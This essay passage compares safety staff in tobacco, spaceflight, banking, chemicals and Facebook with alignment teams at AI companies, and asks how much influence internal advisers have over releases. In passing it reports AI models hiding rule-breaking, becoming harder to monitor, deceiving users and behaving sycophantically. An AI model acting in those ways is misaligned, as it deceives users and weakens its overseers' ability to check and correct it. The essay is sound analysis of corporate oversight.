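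Filtered and low-tar cigarettes had a much larger share of the market. In machine tests, the average American cigarette delivered 38 milligrams of tar in 1954 and 12 milligrams in 1993. But smokers took deeper puffs or smoked more cigarettes to get the nicotine they wanted. Kessler found that the companies knew "light" cigarettes were no safer and used them to discourage smokers from quitting. So the biggest change to the product may have made smoking more common than it would otherwise have been, by giving worried smokers an alternative to quitting. This is an extreme case of the concern that safety work makes products easier to release, because most of the supposed safety benefit did not exist.

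The companies also used safety science to defend ingredients they already sold. According to *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, lawyers for Philip Morris commissioned a report in 1994 by six toxicologists, who concluded that cigarette additives were not hazardous as used. Lawyers preparing a defence have little use for an unwelcome answer and would probably not have published one, although a company that wanted to know whether its additives were dangerous could have commissioned the same report.

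On balance, the scientists influenced what the companies knew and how they defended themselves more than what smokers bought. Kessler found that the companies suppressed research to maintain their public positions, protect themselves in lawsuits and avoid regulation (finding 4034, reproduced in *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco*, 2009). Each reason became stronger as the findings got worse, so the scientists had the least influence when their findings were most serious.

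The law also gave companies a reason to do less research. The D.C. Circuit held that courts may infer an intent to defraud from a pattern of corporate research that contradicts what a company says in public. The rule is fair, but a company can avoid creating such evidence either by telling the truth or by doing less research. Executives could close a laboratory without breaking any rule about testing. Nobody required Reynolds to keep exposing rats to smoke, and Waxman said Philip Morris probably had no legal duty to publish DeNoble's study.

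### The comparison with technology companies

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare how large technology companies fund universities with how tobacco companies did. They argue that such funding helps a company look socially responsible, influence events and decisions at universities, steer the questions that individual scientists study, and find sympathetic academics it can later use.

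This resembles the 1954 committee more than it does DeNoble's laboratory. A university researcher with a grant can usually publish an unwelcome result and apply elsewhere for the next grant, whereas DeNoble needed his employer's permission to publish. A grant's influence is weaker but reaches more people. In *When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry*, a pathologist named Sommers observes that some institutions had once refused money from the industry's research council, but that none did by the time he spoke. In 1982, an Australian university decided to refuse tobacco money only if the company would be publicly named as the source, a policy that did more to protect the university's reputation than its research.

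Abdalla and Abdalla's argument bears indirectly on alignment teams. Executives are more likely to take a warning from safety staff seriously if outside experts can confirm it, and independent academics are among the few who could. If those academics depend on AI companies for money, computing power or access to models, safety staff may have fewer allies outside the company. But the comparison with tobacco companies does not show whether staff inside a company influence its releases.

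#### Amodei's version

In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI companies that kept quiet about risks could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and did not talk about them. The programme broadcast Wigand's accusations in 1996, after CBS had held the interview back for fear of a lawsuit.

Amodei was defending disclosure, and Anthropic had announced before the interview aired that it had stopped a cyberattack carried out with AI (Fortune, 2025). CBS News reports that some people in Silicon Valley accuse him of exaggerating the danger to help Anthropic's business. He replied that outsiders can already check some of what Anthropic says.

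A company can be candid about danger and still make every decision itself. Amodei seemed to recognise this. He also told the interviewer that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making such decisions, and when asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, he said no one had. If the tobacco companies had published everything their scientists found, smokers would have been much better informed, but the same executives would still have decided whether to sell Liggett's cigarette.

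#### Where the likeness holds

AI developers have the same basic control over in-house research that Philip Morris had. They own the models and the results, and they decide which results to publish and which models to release. An alignment researcher can't take an unreleased model to a university to repeat an experiment. Confidentiality agreements bind former staff, as they bound DeNoble, and the dismissals at OpenAI have made contact with outsiders look risky for current staff.

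The tobacco records also suggest that lawyers deserve more attention than they usually get in arguments about AI safety. The important conflict at tobacco companies was often between scientists and the legal department, with sales staff hardly involved. An AI developer that expects many lawsuits over harm from its models will have similar reasons to limit what its researchers investigate or put in writing. But California's framework law, which had no equivalent for tobacco companies, makes it harder for AI developers to avoid bad news by not testing.

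#### Where it fails

AI companies publish findings that tobacco executives would have kept secret, such as Astra's falling monitorability and Mythos Preview's attempts to hide rule-breaking. The heads of the leading AI companies also say their product could be catastrophic, whereas tobacco companies spent decades denying the central danger of theirs. But AI companies still choose which findings to publish. DeNoble's published papers show that a company can release some research while withholding the most damaging part, so outsiders can't call a company open until they know what it left out.

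AI developers also compete over safety, which cigarette makers tried to avoid doing. This gives their safety staff an argument that Liggett's scientists lacked, at least if customers can tell real safety from misleading claims like those used to sell "light" cigarettes.

Many alignment researchers took their jobs because they feared what AI might do. This distinguishes them from tobacco scientists less than it seems to, since Wigand also said he had joined to make a less harmful product. But he was one executive among colleagues with other aims, whereas many Anthropic employees share the researchers' fear. That would make it harder for Anthropic to fire a whole laboratory in one day, as Reynolds did.

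The largest difference between the tobacco and AI cases is how much people know about the harm. By the 1950s, scientists could count deaths from lung cancer and compare smokers with non-smokers. Alignment researchers have no such data on the catastrophes they fear, and the model misbehaviour they have observed so far has mostly done limited damage. An executive who releases a model despite a warning may honestly disagree about the risk. By the time Reynolds closed its laboratory, it was much harder for a tobacco executive to claim that about cigarettes.

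Kessler found that scientists reached no consensus on the harm of smoking until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. In the decade before, the companies' own researchers recognized the harm ahead of that consensus, and executives used the remaining uncertainty to reassure the public. Uncertainty about AI could likewise give executives an honest reason to disagree with their staff or an excuse to ignore them, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

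The likeness to tobacco companies would be much stronger if an internal record showed that an AI company had stopped an alignment study, or blocked its publication, because the results threatened a launch or could hurt the company in court, while telling the public that the danger was unproven. A researcher's complaint about a slow or heavily edited paper would not be enough, since companies have ordinary reasons to delay and edit papers. The best evidence would include the original finding, the order to stop and the name of the person who gave it. Nobody has published such a record about an AI developer's alignment research. That is only mildly reassuring, because DeNoble's study took about ten years to come out, and a quarter of a century passed before Reynolds's closure of its laboratory was described in a deposition.

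## Safety staff in spaceflight, banking, chemicals and social media

Tobacco scientists were in an unusually bad position, because honest advice would have condemned their employers' whole product. NASA did not want to lose a space shuttle, and few bankers want their bank to fail. Safety staff in such organisations mostly share their employer's aim and argue with it about how risky a particular launch or trade is. Alignment researchers at an AI company are in a similar position.

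There is also good evidence on these industries. Public inquiries examined two of NASA's decisions in detail, and economists have compared dozens of banks and thousands of chemical plants. There is less evidence on social media, and most of it comes from documents that a former Facebook employee copied.

### Spaceflight

Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to hold in burning gas. In July 1985, one of its engineers, Roger Boisjoly, warned Bob Lund, the vice president of engineering, that a shuttle could explode if the company did not deal with problems with the O-rings. The following January, with record cold forecast for the launch of Challenger, Boisjoly and his colleagues persuaded Lund that the flight should wait, as the Online Ethics Center recounts. Thiokol advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit.

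Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, challenged the advice in a teleconference the night before the launch. One of them, George Hardy, said he was appalled by it but would not launch against it. Thiokol therefore had something close to stop authority, and anyone who wanted to launch on time had to change its mind. NASA was also one of its major customers. During a break in the call, a senior Thiokol executive told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund reversed his position. The engineers still objected, but they had only advisory authority within the company. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

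The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. They also did not clearly understand a concern from Rockwell, another contractor, about ice on the launch pad. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. This is unusually direct evidence of what would have happened, although officials have every reason to say after a disaster that they would have listened. If the commission was right, the engineers' advice failed to stop the launch because the managers in between did not pass it on.

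The engineers had also been losing the argument for years. The commission traced the problem to the original design of the joint, which NASA's own engineers had judged unacceptable. NASA did not accept their judgement and played down the growing problem in briefings for management. By January 1986, the managers on the call had accepted the risk on many flights, all of which had returned. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports that the commission blamed the accident mainly on poor communication and management there, and that this interpretation has dominated later discussion.

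#### What NASA did after Columbia

In February 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged its wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found overconfident managers at NASA who deferred more to cumbersome regulations than to the basics of safety. It had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation. The 1986 inquiry had described a "silent safety" system that budget cuts had left short of staff, independence and authority, and NASA had had 17 years to fix it. Graham Warwick reported for Flightglobal that NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s. The board doubted that vigilance after an accident would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

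The board therefore asked for an independent technical authority. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte. According to Spaceflight Now's copy of the recommendation, the authority would set the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant exceptions. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, so the managers responsible for the shuttle's schedule could not cut its budget.

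These powers would have mattered in both accidents. Managers had come to accept O-ring damage before Challenger and falling foam before Columbia. An engineer who decides what counts as an anomaly can force managers to deal with a problem several flights earlier, instead of having to persuade them on launch day, as an engineer who can only advise must.

According to a later part of the board's report, NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before flying again and report its progress to Congress every year. NASA's own review, *Organizational Structure*, treated the weak authority and independence of its safety and engineering staff as an agency-wide problem. BTW Media reports that NASA created independent engineering capacity and returned the shuttle Discovery to flight in July 2005, after an outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations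 due before launch. Discovery's tank then shed another large piece of foam, and NASA stopped flying to redesign the tank.

The next flight tested the new arrangement. In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching because they thought part of the tank still needed a redesign. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections but decided to launch. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if the shuttle had been damaged. The shuttle returned safely.

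Unlike in 1986, the warning reached the decision-maker unaltered, and the people who gave it kept their position under pressure, but they still could not stop the launch. One safe flight does not show that Griffin was right, just as the earlier safe flights had not shown that the O-rings were sound. But he made the choice knowingly, and everyone could see that it was his.

### Banking

Chief risk officers track a bank's risks across all its businesses and challenge the people who take them. They are the best-studied example of the adviser's role in the three lines of defence. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012; final version 2013) asked whether banks took less risk when these officers had more standing. They studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the country's banking assets at the end of 2007.

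For each year from 1994 to 2009, Ellul and Yerramilli searched the companies' filings for six signs of a strong risk function:

- whether the company had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how that person's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
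- whether the committee met more often than those of other banks

They combined these into a single index using principal component analysis, a method that gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. They mainly studied tail risk, the danger of very large losses, which they measured as the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year.

On those days the average company's shares fell by 4.7%. When the index was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical difference between companies, tail risk the following year was 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the statistical method. That corresponds to a fall of about 4.1% to 4.4% on the worst days. The difference is modest, but companies with a higher index before the financial crisis also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits in 2007 and 2008.

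#### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may take few risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, in which case the officer is not the reason it takes few risks. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks with high tail risk in 1998, when Russia's financial crisis caused many banks heavy losses, had weaker risk functions than other banks over the following decade. They also did not improve them any faster, although the crisis had given the worst hit reason to do so. A bank's attitude to risk therefore seems to last and to influence whom it appoints.

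Ellul and Yerramilli tried to separate the two explanations by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference in culture. The link remained, and the 13.2% figure comes from this comparison. But a bank's culture can change, and a newly cautious chief executive might sell risky assets and promote the risk officer in the same year.

To deal with that, they predicted the strength of each bank's risk function from 2001 onwards using how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. This assumes that the other banks' changes did not affect the bank's risk in any other way. Banks with stronger predicted risk functions still had lower tail risk. The assumption is reasonable but open to challenge, since supervisors may have pressed all banks of a certain size to strengthen their controls and reduce their risks together. Ellul and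 Yerramilli conclude that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result, though such changes could still explain part of it.

#### When the law requires a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered a better test, because it forced banks to fill risk oversight roles they had not chosen to create. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. This officer had to report directly to both the chief executive and the committee, according to *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019). The requirements listed in the paper do not include a right to block a trade or a loan.

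They compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied when the law passed. If the law's other provisions affected both groups equally, any difference in how their risk changed should come from the new officers and committees. They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold for committees with banks just below it. They could not do the same at the $50 billion threshold for risk officers because too few banks were near it.

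CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) summarises the final results. The researchers ran 120 versions of the test, using several measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, about as often as expected by chance, and rose significantly in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant effect. Banks became less risky after Dodd-Frank passed, but not because of the officers and committees it made them add.

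This is compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's findings, because their index measured how much standing a risk officer had, while the Dodd-Frank study tested whether simply having one helped. By 2008, every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had someone they counted as a chief risk officer, yet even in 2009 fewer than half of those officers were among the five best-paid executives. A bank that appoints a risk officer only because the law requires it may well give that person little standing. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite a 2012 study which found that banks whose risk officer reported to the board had better share returns during the financial crisis, while having a risk committee made no difference.

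Risk officers may have encouraged some kinds of risk. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, asked why banks' holdings of complex new derivatives soared after many banks appointed chief risk officers. They suggest that these officers arrived wanting to maximise returns for a given amount of risk, which made derivatives attractive. Pernell says in a press release from the American Sociological Association that the officers came to see a bank's safety margin as a waste of shareholders' money. Other managers may also have become less careful because someone else was now responsible for risk.

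This resembles the risk compensation described earlier, except that a manager may relax merely because the company has hired a risk officer, whatever the officer finds. The study also suggests that specialists can come to see their job differently. An alignment team could start by asking whether a model is safe and end up asking how much freedom the company can give the model without exceeding the published limit.

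Bank supervisors can punish a bank far more easily than anyone can punish an AI developer. But Ellul and Yerramilli note that deposit insurance and the expectation that governments will rescue large banks give the people who lend to banks less reason to discipline them. When outside discipline is weak, internal risk officers matter more, but executives have less reason to listen to them.

### Chemicals

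The chemical industry is an example of companies promising to be careful and checking themselves. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion of the industry was also falling, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed it favourably, less than half the share of ten years earlier. Its American trade association responded to the leak and the decline in public opinion by launching Responsible Care in 1989. All members had to join the programme, which had six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

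The codes required companies to employ certain specialists and carry out certain tasks, but each company set its own pollution targets and decided how much authority the specialists had. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which went to the association without any outside check. One member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so for that reason.

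King and Lenox (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000) compared members with non-members, using the toxic chemical emissions that American plants must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals, giving more weight to those with a lower threshold for reporting a spill as an emergency. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and its branch of the industry, and measured how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

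Firms that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members, possibly because they wanted help or protection from criticism. Members did not improve any faster than non-members, and in one type of analysis they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that membership did harm. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and without a comparison with non-members, a company could easily have credited the programme for the reduction.

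In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought the first study had not properly accounted for which firms join. Few firms had changed their membership, which made the effect of joining hard to estimate, and some output data were poor. A plant whose production had fallen by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80. They examined 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, and predicted a firm's membership partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it cheaper for the firm to join without changing what its plant in Louisiana emits. They also found no reduction in pollution relative to output. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable non-members, about as much as the industry normally cuts in a year.

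#### After outside certification

The programme responded to such criticism. One of its representatives said in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. Outside certification became mandatory for members from 2005. Andrew King, one of the original critics, wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a government report, his research with Lenox had directly helped improve the programme.

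The change seems to have had little effect on pollution. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on members' emissions, on average. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no statistically significant effect on how often accidents happened or how severe they were. Accidents are rare, so a small improvement would be hard to detect, but that problem does not apply to the emissions study.

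The most likely reason is that the programme mainly governed how companies managed pollution and let them decide how much to emit. An auditor can truthfully certify that a company has a procedure for reducing emissions even if its emissions stay the same. Losing the certificate also does a company little harm unless a customer or regulator cares about it.

King and Lenox contrast this with American nuclear power, whose operators also set up an industry body to inspect one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant, backed that body. The body twice showed the commission its assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite research that credits the arrangement with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. Nuclear operators were also few in number and faced little competition, so the threat of closure may not explain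 all of the reduction.

### Facebook's integrity staff

Integrity staff at Facebook worked to reduce misinformation, hate and other harms. They were part of the product organisation and could test and propose changes, but product executives, and ultimately the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, decided whether to adopt them. In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager on one of these teams, gave thousands of pages of internal documents to regulators, Congress and the Wall Street Journal.

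The most useful case concerns Facebook's news feed, which in 2018 began to favour posts that were likely to attract comments and shares. Facebook's researchers found that this rewarded outrage. Integrity staff tested removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of resharing. In tests, this reduced the spread of false posts, and in spring 2020 Facebook removed the boost for posts about politics and health. Staff then proposed removing it for other subjects. According to an internal account of a meeting about the proposal, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not adopt it if it materially reduced the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase.

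The same team proposed much the same fix twice, with test results both times, and the company accepted only the narrower version. This suggests that the evidence persuaded executives that the fix worked, but that they would not accept the loss of interaction beyond the most sensitive subjects. Better research would not have changed that refusal unless it had shown a smaller loss. Otherwise, the team could have had a larger effect only if someone had made the harm more expensive for Facebook.

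Facebook also prepared emergency measures to slow the spread of dangerous posts around the American election of November 2020. It relaxed some of them afterwards and restored several during the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Executives were therefore willing to use the tools staff had developed during a crisis, but not to keep all of them in place. In December 2020, Facebook dissolved the civic integrity team, where Haugen worked, and said it was spreading the work across other teams.

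This evidence is weaker than that for banks or chemical plants. Haugen chose which documents to copy, and Facebook complained that the resulting articles misrepresented its work. Outsiders had few ways to punish the company, because American law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. Some advertisers left briefly in 2020, but Facebook had millions of others.

### Authority, reporting lines and outside sanctions

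| Case | Safety staff's authority | Whom they reported to | Who outside could punish the organisation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Engineers could advise; Thiokol's managers could in practice hold up a launch | Thiokol's managers, who dealt with NASA's booster managers | NASA could penalise Thiokol as a customer; Congress controlled NASA's budget | Managers reversed the advice and did not pass it to the top |
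| NASA after Columbia | Independent engineers; senior advisers could vote against a launch but not block it | Agency leaders outside the shuttle programme | Congress | In 2006, the administrator heard two objections and launched |
| American banks | Advisory under Dodd-Frank | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Bank supervisors | Strong officers went with lower tail risk; compulsory appointments had no clear effect |
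| Responsible Care | Left to each company | Company management | Regulators, but only for breaking the law; the association could expel members | Members cut pollution no faster than others, with or without certification |
| Facebook | Advisory | Product executives and Zuckerberg | Advertisers; little legal liability for users' posts | Adopted a fix for politics and health, refused to extend it |

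Safety staff could not stop a launch, a trade or a product on their own in any of these cases, so the cases don't test what happens when a company gives them that power. They do allow a comparison between weaker and stronger advisers. Advice was more likely to be followed when the advisers had high rank and could reach the top without going through the managers responsible for the schedule. But NASA's later advisers had both advantages and were still overruled in 2006.

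The effect of outside punishment is harder to isolate. Banks had strict supervisors, yet legally requiring them to add a risk officer made no measurable difference. Nuclear plants faced both the threat of punishment and inspectors who knew what happened inside each plant and were willing to tell the regulator. A supervisor who learns of a danger only from the company's own reports has much less power over the company.

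### How far the pattern carries over to AI developers

The Challenger case applies most directly to AI companies, because it concerned how advice travels inside an organisation. The person who decides on a launch may never see the original warning, as allegedly happened when Google's reviewers raised concerns about Bard. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, which is one of the powers the Columbia board wanted for NASA's engineers, but it lacks the separation from management that the board also wanted. A safety team with its own budget and computing power, and sole authority to grant exceptions to the company's rules, would be closer to what the board wanted.

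The bank studies are a reason to be sceptical of laws that only require a company to have a safety officer or a framework. Developers that already took safety seriously would comply easily, and the others might appoint someone with no influence. Outsiders would learn more by following Ellul and Yerramilli's approach and recording whether the head of safety is a senior executive, how that person's pay compares with the head of research's, and how often the board's safety committee meets. AI companies now keep most of this secret, but a listed company has to disclose some of it.

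Even with such an index, nobody could repeat the bank study on AI developers. Ellul and Yerramilli had 72 companies and 16 years of share prices, whereas there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they have existed in their present form for a few years. It would also be harder than with banks to separate the effect of safety staff from a company's existing caution. Anthropic recruits people because they worry about AI, so its safety staff and its executives may be cautious for the same reason. If Anthropic released models more carefully than xAI, researchers could not tell from that comparison how much of the difference was due to the alignment team.

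Responsible Care looks much like the White House accord of September 2026, which has outside auditors but no penalties. The chemical industry's experience suggests that such audits will do little if they check only whether a company has followed its own procedures. Researchers could discover this because American law made every large plant report its emissions, including plants outside the programme. AI developers have no comparable duty to report how often their models deceive users or violate their instructions. A public register that counted such incidents the same way at every company would test the companies' promises better than another certificate would.

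Facebook's business is the most similar to an AI company's. It could change its product for billions of people overnight and measure the effect on users within days. OpenAI also measured the effect on users before it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o. Executives at both companies had precise figures for what users liked and much vaguer ones for harm. Alignment teams can narrow that gap by measuring misbehaviour as carefully as their colleagues measure engagement, but the company will still have to decide how much engagement to give up.

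The comparison with spaceflight is weakest on how visible failures are. Challenger broke apart in public view, and investigators could trace the failure to one joint and one telephone call. A misaligned model might do its damage slowly, inside the company, or in a way that nobody connects to a particular release. NASA reformed its safety organisation only after two disasters that it could not deny. AI companies can also withdraw or restrict a model after launch, which NASA could not do with a shuttle in flight. That makes some releases less dangerous than a shuttle launch and gives executives a legitimate reason to overrule a warning, a decision that would have been much harder to defend at NASA.
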